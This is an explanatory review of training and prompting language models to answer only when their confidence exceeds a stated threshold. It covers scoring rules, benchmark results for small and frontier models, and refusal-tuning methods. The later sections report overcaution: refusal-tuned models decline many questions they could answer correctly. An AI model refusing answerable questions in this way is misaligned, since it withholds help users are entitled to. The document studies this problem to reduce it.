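# Training language models to honor threshold-conditioned answering instructions

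## The instruction and the scoring rule behind it

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Chatbots that run on such models will answer nearly any factual question, and some of their answers are plausible but false. Researchers call these hallucinations. One remedy is to have the model decline, with a reply such as "I don't know", when its answer would probably be wrong. How much doubt should make it decline depends on who is asking, because a wrong guess does much more harm in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz.

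A threshold-conditioned answering instruction puts that choice into the prompt, the text a user gives the model. The user names a figure, the stated threshold t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t, and otherwise abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed the wording that much of the later work copies. Their sentence follows the question, opens with "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scores: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1−t) points for a mistake. With t at 75%, a prompt along these lines would read:

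> In what year did the first railway station in Tartu open? Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0.

No separate program reads a confidence score and hides the doubtful answers. The model has to make the decision itself, in the reply.

The same four researchers later shortened the rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In the newer version, the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and an abstention counts as 75% correct. Both versions call for the same behavior, as the arithmetic below shows.

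### Why ordinary grading rewards a guess

No language model can know every fact. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, are hard to learn unless the text repeats them. Kalai and colleagues proved, for an idealized setting, that after this stage a model will hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model would give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Later training could in principle replace those errors with "I don't know". They attribute the survival of so many errors to the way models are graded.

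Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining therefore earns the same score as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of earning a point. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the first paper, gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while declining to answer always scores zero. More generally, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer, at least one candidate must have a probability above zero, so some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

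This kind of grading is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

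Kalai and colleagues tested this outside the classroom analogy in a small experiment in their 2026 paper, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had four leading models answer every question twice, judge whether their two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors with this check, but its share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the more careful version lower. If each error loses a point, the more careful version ranks higher, with 0.52 points per question compared with 0.43 without the check. The other three models showed the same reversal.

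This is good evidence of what a leaderboard favors, but it doesn't show that leaderboards made the models guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores. In training, the score changes the model directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual reward for reinforcement learning on checkable questions is also binary, so it favors an attempt whenever the chance of success is above zero.

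### The break-even rule

The penalty t/(1−t) looks arbitrary, but it is the one number that puts the break-even point at t. Write q for the probability that the model's answer to a given question is correct. Answering earns 1 point with probability q and loses t/(1−t) points with probability 1−q, so

expected score of answering = q − (1−q) · t/(1−t) = (q−t)/(1−t).

Putting the middle expression over the common denominator 1−t gives the numerator q(1−t) − t(1−q). The two qt terms cancel, leaving q−t, which gives the last expression. Since 1−t is positive for any threshold below 100%, the result has the same sign as q−t. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better than abstaining when q is above t, worse when q is below t, and equally good when they are equal.

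When t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so each error cancels out three correct answers. A model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer.

Conversely, any fixed error penalty λ implies a threshold of λ/(1+λ), even if no one states it. Plain right-or-wrong grading has λ = 0, which implies a threshold of 0, so the model should always guess. Anthropic has used a "net score" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention, which implies a threshold of 50%. A penalty of 9 implies 90%, a penalty of 99 implies 99%, and the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%.

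(Readers who go to the 2025 paper will find a penalty of 2 printed beside t = 0.75. That is a slip. A penalty of 2 breaks even at two thirds, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a study of openly available models, used the correct 3 when testing the wording. The paper also describes the ideal model as saying "I don't know" when its chance of being right is *greater* than the target, where the argument requires *less*.)

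Two other sets of scores lead to the same decisions. Multiplying all three scores by 1−t gives 1−t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error, so the expected score of answering is q−t. Adding t to each of these gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering then has an expected score of q and abstaining scores t, so answering is better only when q exceeds t. The shorter 2026 instruction uses this last scale. Kalai and colleagues preferred it because the incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

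| Scale, at t = 0.75 | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Expected score of answering, q = 0.6 | Expected score of answering, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Bounded penalty | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In every row, answering beats abstaining at q = 0.8 and loses to it at q = 0.6. The size of the gap differs between scales, however, which can mislead when comparing results. At t = 0.9, an advantage of 0.01 on the abstention-credit scale is an advantage of 0.1 on the error-penalty scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) chose between scales partly because very large penalties can destabilize training.

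C. K. Chow published the corresponding rule for automatic recognition systems in 1970, and exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as the SAT once did and India's JEE does. Kalai and colleagues added the proposals to tell the model the rule and to build it into mainstream tests, instead of setting up separate hallucination tests that few people look at. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model could score best under every penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better under a harsh penalty and a bold model under a mild one, so no model is best under both unless it is always right.

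In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, student notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out that the threshold is hard to choose because the harm from an error varies. A wrong figure for an elevator's capacity is far worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym, and the same birthday error can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in a hospital. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that "correct, wrong or abstain" leaves out the hedged answer ("I would guess 1876") that a careful person often gives.

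### Counting results on 100 questions

Models that answer about the same share of questions correctly can differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

*Coverage* is the share of questions a model answers, here 48% for the first model and 99% for o4-mini. *Accuracy among answered questions* is the share of those answers that are correct, which is 46% (22 of 48) for the first model and 24% (24 of 99) for o4-mini. The *wrong-answer share* is the share of all questions answered incorrectly, 26% and 75% respectively. Papers often report "accuracy" or "hallucination rate" without giving the denominator. Wu and colleagues, for instance, divide correct answers by all questions, while He and colleagues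 divide them by the questions answered. O4-mini is slightly ahead by the first method, 24% to 22%, but far behind by the second.

The *always-abstain baseline* is a policy that never answers. It scores 0 on the error-penalty scale at every threshold, so a model with a negative score would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

| | Coverage | Accuracy among answered | Wrong-answer share | Score per question, t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
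|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 48% | 46% | 26% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 99% | 24% | 75% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's figures come from ordinary prompts without a threshold. The last columns apply the penalties afterward, so they don't test whether the models follow a threshold instruction, but they do show how the measures are related. The score per question equals coverage times (accuracy among answered − t)/(1−t), so a model scores higher than it would by never answering exactly when its accuracy among answered questions is above t. The more careful model does so only for thresholds below 46%.

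A falling wrong-answer share is weak evidence on its own that training has taught a model *which* questions to decline. Suppose o4-mini refused questions at random until it answered only 48 of the 100. It would get about 12 right and 36 wrong. Its wrong-answer share would fall from 75% to 36%, but random refusal would not raise its accuracy among answered questions, which would still be 24%. Showing that the model has learned which questions to decline requires a rise in that accuracy, or more correct answers than another policy gets at the same coverage.

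High accuracy among answered questions can mislead in the other direction. He et al. aim for this accuracy to be at least t. A model that knew q exactly and followed the break-even rule would meet the goal, since an average of numbers above t is also above t. But a model can meet the goal without following the rule. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and a model answers 40 easy questions with q = 0.95 and 20 hard ones with q = 0.5. It can expect to get 48 of the 60 correct, or 80%, which is above the threshold. But it can expect the 20 hard answers to earn 10 points and lose 30, so it should have declined all of them.

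### What obeying takes

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds t. Compliance that is also beneficial requires three conditions, each of which can fail separately.

The instruction must let the model abstain. Many models almost never decline a short factual question unless the prompt offers the option, and a model that never declines cannot follow any threshold above zero. But explicitly allowing "I don't know" as a reply can raise the abstention rate whatever the threshold is, so a higher rate after adding the instruction is poor evidence that the threshold had any effect.

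The model also needs a usable estimate of q. Researchers can, for example, ask the model for a percentage, or show it a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability the model gives to the word "True", a measure known as P(True). An estimate is *calibrated* if it matches the facts on average, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that reported its overall accuracy as its estimate for every question would be calibrated, but the estimates would not help it choose which questions to answer. A model that complies by Moon's definition can still lose points if it estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 50%.

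Finally, the model has to compare the estimate with t and use the result to decide whether to answer. A model with accurate estimates could still answer the same questions at a threshold of 50% as at 90% if nothing connects the threshold in the prompt to that decision.

Nobody can look up a model's "own probability", so Moon tests for consequences of compliance instead. If a compliant model's beliefs about the questions stay fixed while the threshold t changes, its coverage can't rise as t rises, and it can't answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. Violations count against compliance, though stating a threshold might itself shift the model's beliefs. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a model that declines every question at every threshold also passes.

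### Two ways to train for it

Developers first pretrain a chatbot on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then use post-training to shape how it replies. Attempts to teach the threshold rule take place during post-training and are of two main kinds.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts, each with the reply they want, and adjust the model's numerical weights to make those replies more probable. In refusal-aware tuning, some of the wanted replies are "I don't know", and developers usually decide which by checking what the model gets right before training. To add a threshold, they show the same question under different values of t. Moon did this with an estimate of q from a recalibrated P(True), so that a question estimated at 0.7 came with its answer when the prompt said 50% and with "I don't know" when it said 90%. The examples can only be as accurate as these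 estimates. The model is also trained only on decisions that someone else derived from the scoring rule, without being scored by the rule itself.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses instead of copying a target reply, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics or trivia, a program can do the grading at scale. The method seems well suited to the threshold rule because the prompt can state t and the matching scores can serve as the reward. The derivation guarantees that a model that learns to maximize this reward perfectly will answer exactly when q exceeds t, but it doesn't show how close a real training run will come to that behavior.

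Most of the experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the model and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. It then divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores to get the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The division by the spread matters a great deal for thresholds.

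The model therefore learns from a group only when the responses in it score differently. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard question at t = 0.75, and all eight are wrong. Each scores −3, which is also the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. An abstention would have scored 0, far above the others, but the model sampled none.

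## How models respond to a stated threshold before any training

Chatbots already follow many instructions, so a model might obey a stated threshold without training on thresholds. How well it does so is the baseline that such training has to beat. The models below had gone through ordinary post-training, and the experimenters changed only the prompt.

Moon tested the conditions for compliance one at a time. The main set consisted of 12 model versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, taken from three successive post-training stages of four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, served as an exploratory check. The 1,000 questions have short factual answers. Half come from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. A separate language model graded each reply as correct,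 wrong or an abstention.

With the shorter 2026 instruction at t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored below the always-abstain baseline, between −0.23 and −1.08 points per question. The scores alone don't show why, because the Tulu 3 versions abstained on only 5% or 6% of questions, while the OLMo 3 versions abstained on 48% to 70%. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, so their limited knowledge left them few points to earn.

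### One line about the form of the reply

To separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of being allowed to decline, Moon took 500 of the questions and independently varied the threshold and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." That line contains no number, so it cannot by itself explain why a model would decline more often at 90% than at 50%.

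Share of questions on which each model abstained (%):

| | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Rule plus line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| **Mean of the 12 versions** | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
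| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

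Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. At the same threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to keep the reply to a few words gave 9%, and permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%. Moon's line both specifies the abstaining reply and forbids anything longer, and the experiment can't fully separate those effects. But since asking for brevity alone lowered abstention and permission alone raised it, specifying the reply probably accounts for most of the line's effect.

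Limited room to abstain can't fully explain why abstention failed to rise with the threshold. It may partly explain the result for the 12 main versions, since a model that already declines 93% of questions at t = 0.5 can't decline many more. But abstention also failed to rise without the line, when there was plenty of room. Four of the exploratory models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, had room even with the line. They abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between the lowest threshold and the highest.

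For a rough estimate of how much abstention should have changed with the threshold, Moon recalibrates each model's P(True) against the correct answers and applies the threshold outside the model. On average over the 12 versions, this procedure declined 54% of the questions at t = 0.5, 83% at 0.75 and 96% at 0.9. The models with the extra line declined a bit over 90% at every threshold, which is about right for a threshold between 0.75 and 0.9 but far too cautious for 0.5.

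The models did not abstain at random, though. With the line, the 12 versions answered only 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with the 47% expected from a random selection of questions. At t = 0.75, that is about 8 correct answers and 1 or 2 wrong ones per 100 questions. The models could therefore pick out safer questions before any threshold training, even though the stated number barely affected how many they answered.

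That ability can disappear on harder questions. Moon also tested the final version of each of the four main models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. At t = 0.75, OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of them, and all 24 of its answers were wrong.

OLMo 2 32B, one of the larger models, scored +0.33 per question at t = 0.75 when given the rule and no extra line, well above the always-abstain baseline. It answered 64% of the questions, and its score implies that about 88% of those answers were right. Yet it abstained slightly less at thresholds of 75% and 90% than at 50%, so a good score at one threshold can come from a fixed level of caution that happens to suit that threshold.

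### Comparing decisions on the same question

Average abstention rates could hide how consistently a model follows the threshold, because decisions on different questions might move in opposite directions. For the monotonicity check, which treats each question separately, Moon asked every question at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99% and compared the five decisions in order. A model that estimates an 80% chance of answering a question correctly should answer at 50% and 75% and decline at the other three. Whatever the estimate, all answers must come before any abstentions as the threshold rises. Only six of the 32 possible sequences of five decisions have that form.

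Without the extra line, models broke the rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, with a mean of 13.5%. The final version of OLMo 3 broke it most often. A model that answered at random 30% of the time, regardless of the question, would break the rule on about 71% of questions, so OLMo 3 does much better than random but is still far from consistent. The low figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because a model that almost always answers has few chances to contradict itself. A model that abstained at random 5% of the time would break the rule on only about 18% of questions.

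This result has two caveats. A stated threshold could shift a model's beliefs, as the preceding section mentioned, and some of the reversals may be near-ties that any change to the prompt would reverse. When Moon had OLMo 3 answer 100 questions five times each at t = 0.75, with some randomness in word choice, it made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an abstention. OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 rarely abstained explicitly, and the grading model inferred most of their abstentions from replies that never committed to an answer. When Moon counted only abstentions stated in the first sentence, the three versions of OLMo 3 broke the rule on 32% to 54% of questions, and every other version broke it on at most 2.3%.

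With the extra line, violations fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, but a model can get a low violation rate by declining nearly everything. Doing so would even comply with the instruction if the model believed that nearly every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and its best guesses on those were right 32% of the time. As a group, those questions warranted abstention, but the recalibrated P(True) shows that they included many with better odds. Averaged over the 12 versions, 46% of the questions were worth answering at t = 0.5 by this measure, and 71% of those answers were correct.

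### Giving the model its probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate to compare it with. Moon's probe rules out this explanation by supplying the estimate, so the model only has to compare two numbers. The prompt contains a question, the model's own earlier answer, the probability that this answer is correct, and the scoring rule. The model must then reply A to give the answer or B to abstain.

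If the prompt puts the probability at 70%, the model should give the answer when t = 0.5 and withhold it when t = 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of choosing "give" fell between those two thresholds, averaged over the stated probabilities for which the right decision changes (60%, 70%, 80% and 85%). Moon then subtracted the average fall at the stated probabilities for which the right decision stays the same (20%, 40% and 95%), to remove any general shift toward caution that a higher threshold might cause. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

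The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The measure is strict, since a model with its cutoffs in exactly the right places would score only about 0.22 if its behavior changed gradually around them, but the average is far below even that. The final version of OLMo 3, which was among the better ones, became more likely than not to give the answer once the stated probability passed 55% when t was 50%, 64% when t was 75%, and 68% when t was 90%. Its cutoff moved in the right direction, but by 13 points instead of the required 40. In Tulu 3, the estimated cutoff fell as t rose.

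Moon also ran the probe without a real question, telling the model only that it had a candidate answer to some quiz question. The average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. So some of these models can partly do the comparison in the abstract but stop doing it when their own answer is present. One reason may be that Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so the probe doesn't test the comparison cleanly for them. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its weak response is better evidence that it fails to apply the threshold.

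Being able to compare the numbers isn't enough either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the probe and Phi-4 scored 0.31, on a smaller set of 20 questions. Yet their abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points across the same range of thresholds, even with the line that names the reply. Training that only improved a model's confidence estimates would not fix this.

### Heavy penalties and few abstentions

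All of Moon's models are small by current standards, and larger commercial models might do better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with a procedure called RiskEval. Their prompt states the error penalty λ instead of a threshold, so the model has to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence and a penalty of 100 for 99%. The model also has to report its confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

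Abstention hardly changed as the penalty for an error rose to 100, and the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. A second prompt, which instructed the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer and to reply "ABSTAIN" when it was too low, made almost no difference.

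Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam support this conclusion better for some models than for others. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%, far below the 91% or more that the rule required for answering, yet its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time, so it failed to apply the rule. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91%, and given that confidence, answering departed only slightly from the rule. But its reported confidence was far too high, with an average gap of 84 points between confidence and accuracy.

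Applying the rule outside the model, to its stated confidence, shows how much each kind of failure lowered the score. Wang and colleagues divide scores by 1 + λ, which gives the bounded penalty scale of the preceding section. On that scale, GPT-5-nano improved from −0.69 to just below 0, and GPT-4.1-mini from −0.85 to −0.17. All ten models improved but stayed below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. On GPQA Diamond, where the models knew more, the same step raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over all penalties.

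In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) also told frontier models what penalties applied, before training with such penalties. According to Moon's summary of the earlier research, stating the penalties had only a partial effect on abstention.

### Frontier models under a stated threshold

The case study in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a more favorable picture. In February 2026, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 every SimpleQA question, using each provider's default settings. Each model answered every question twice at each threshold of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The instruction at 0 was never to abstain, and the instructions at the other thresholds gave the threshold and the matching credit for abstaining. The models also answered the questions with no rule, and the researchers scored those same answers under every penalty.

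Models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, whereas Moon's small models did not. Adjusting abstention to the threshold also improved the scores, which the table reports on a scale where never answering earns 0.

| | t = 0.5, not stated | Stated | t = 0.75, not stated | Stated | t = 0.9, not stated | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
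| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.83 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.92 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

(The "not stated" figures for 75% and 90% are approximate and follow from the published scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 with no penalty and 0.43 with a penalty of 1, so it got 28% of the questions wrong, and a penalty of 3 gives 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13. The "stated" figures for those thresholds are the ones Moon quotes from the paper's supplementary data.)

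The t = 0.5 columns help show whether the models did better than random refusal. Refusing at random shrinks a score toward zero, so it can't raise a positive score. All four scores were already positive and still rose, most clearly for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those models must have declined mainly questions they would have got wrong, or given better answers to the rest. The improvement is larger at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, but it is weaker evidence because random refusal also raises negative scores.

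Stating the threshold made the models more cautious, but they still answered too often, and every score at 75% and 90% remained negative. At t = 0.9 each wrong answer loses 9 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means that at least 17% of all its replies were wrong answers. The same calculation gives at least 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both minimums assume that the model got nothing right, which is impossible, so the true shares are higher. A model that followed the rule with accurate estimates would get fewer than 10% of the answers it gave wrong.

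Having each model abstain when its two answers disagreed, as in the experiment without a stated rule, recovered part of the loss. At t = 0.5, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped all four models at every threshold. The models' answers therefore contained information about their reliability that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer.

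In the same paper, GPT-5-mini with no rule in the prompt answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. When told never to abstain, the lowest setting on the scale, it declined 1.5%, and its correct answers rose to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the rule. The model could therefore stop abstaining on request, and its ordinary abstentions were well chosen. The models have difficulty with the middle of the range, where the instruction calls for a particular amount of caution.

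### Responding by the wrong amount

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, make the strongest case that models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer, as following a threshold requires. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, measured each model's confidence, and then added abstention as a fifth option. Lower confidence predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the other factors they tested. To test whether confidence causes the change in abstention, they altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was answering. Adding a pattern typical of high confidence made it abstain less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more often.

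In the last phase, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence and give the answer only if that rating exceeded a stated threshold. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models use their confidence to carry out such a policy. Moon's account of the same work adds that large models abstained more as the threshold rose but deviated from it, with GPT-4o abstaining on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. If one of the four options is correct, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that believed this and followed the rule would never abstain at 10%. GPT-4o abstained too often at a low threshold, whereas the models in Kalai's study answered too often at high ones. The choice of models may also make the general conclusion look slightly stronger than it is, because Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analyses after it abstained on only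 4% of questions when first offered the option.

Two more studies fit this pattern, again according to Moon's summary. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Cheng-Kuang Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but didn't refuse in the way that would earn the most points. The models chose better when they made the decision on its own, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that selective answering depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

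A reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors would be interchangeable to a model that followed the scoring rule. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns r points and an error loses λ points, the model should answer when q − (1−q)λ > r, where q is its probability of being correct. This rearranges to q > (r+λ)/(1+λ), so a reward of 0.5 with no penalty and a penalty of 1 with no reward both put the threshold at 50%. A model that treats these two cases very differently is reacting to the mention of a reward rather than the threshold it implies. Moon suggests that *whether* abstaining earns a reward matters more to models than how large the reward is. That would also explain why raising t had little effect on the small models, since t is the reward in the 2026 wording.

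The models in RiskEval hardly responded to the stakes, while those in Kalai's case study did, and the reason is unclear. The two experiments used different models and questions, and RiskEval relied mostly on smaller or cheaper models. RiskEval's prompt also required the model to convert the penalty into a threshold, but this probably explains little, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results with penalties in a small-scale test. A more likely cause is that RiskEval's prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which discourages abstaining. Moon's results show that a single line of this kind can have a strong effect.

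## Fine-tuning on refusal examples, without and with a stated threshold

Early refusal-aware tuning trained models on examples of declining to answer, with no threshold in the prompt. The models learned a single division between questions to answer and questions to refuse, and users could not adjust it.

### One fixed boundary

Later work builds on *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. Each training example then contained the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model was sure. The example ended with "I am sure" if the model's own attempt had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. At test time, "unsure" counts as a refusal. For refusals, most later work drops the answer and makes "I don't know" the whole reply.

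R-Tuning was tested on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on subjects both inside and outside the training set. The main measure, average precision, is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on two datasets. Most of the gains were below 3 points, but with the largest model three of the four were between 10 and 17 points. In two of those three, ordinary fine-tuning had done worse on the 13-billion model than on the 7-billion one, so part of the gap comes from a weak baseline.

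The tuned models also refused 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as questions about invented concepts. The models without refusal training refused at most 35%, although their prompts allowed refusals. High refusal rates on these questions are weak evidence that the tuned models refuse selectively, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Better evidence is that the original model was also highly accurate on the questions that the tuned model answered.

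The boundary is fixed because each label records a single attempt. A question with a 55% chance of success and one with a 95% chance get the same "I am sure" label if both attempts happen to succeed. A model trained on such labels learns roughly how often it gets similar questions right, so its more likely reply should switch from "unsure" to "sure" when that rate passes about one half. A user who needs 90% certainty cannot ask for it. Zhang and colleagues list the method's binary confidence among its limitations.

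### Refusing too much

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model refuses questions it knows after fine-tuning on refusal examples. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. By that strict standard, the model knew 45% of the test questions. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.6% of all questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, so 83% of the answers it gave were right. But it also refused 43% of the questions it knew.

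Preference training, which teaches the model to favor one reply in a pair over the other, reduced the problem. The preferred reply was a correct answer over a refusal for known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer for unknown ones. Correct answers rose to 39.3% of all questions, while justified refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) also identifies excessive refusal, and defines an "over-conservativeness" score that measures how often a trained model refuses questions it could answer before training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to two conflicts in the training data. First, questions that the model represents almost identically can carry opposite labels because it got one right and the other wrong. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. In one test, 69% of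 the questions that the model had mostly failed became easier for it after a short round of training, yet their labels would still have been "I don't know". The paper's method, CRaFT, leaves out unknown questions that are becoming easier. Of the remaining unknown questions, it keeps those with the least certain answers as refusal examples.

CRaFT improved the balance between right and wrong answers mostly by choosing better which questions to refuse, without making refusals rarer. Across two models and four test sets, it usually produced far fewer wrong answers than plain refusal tuning, but it also produced fewer correct ones in seven of the eight cases.

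In one of their tests, refusal tuning did no better than refusing at random. Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions (real Google searches), started with 40.3% right and 59.7% wrong. Plain refusal tuning cut the wrong-answer share to 25.6%, but correct answers fell to 17.2%, so accuracy among answered questions stayed at 40%. This comparison may slightly understate how well the refusals were chosen, because ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA lowered that accuracy to 30%, and refusal tuning may have made the underlying answers worse too. On TriviaQA itself, refusal tuning raised the same model's accuracy among answered questions from 67% to 77%.

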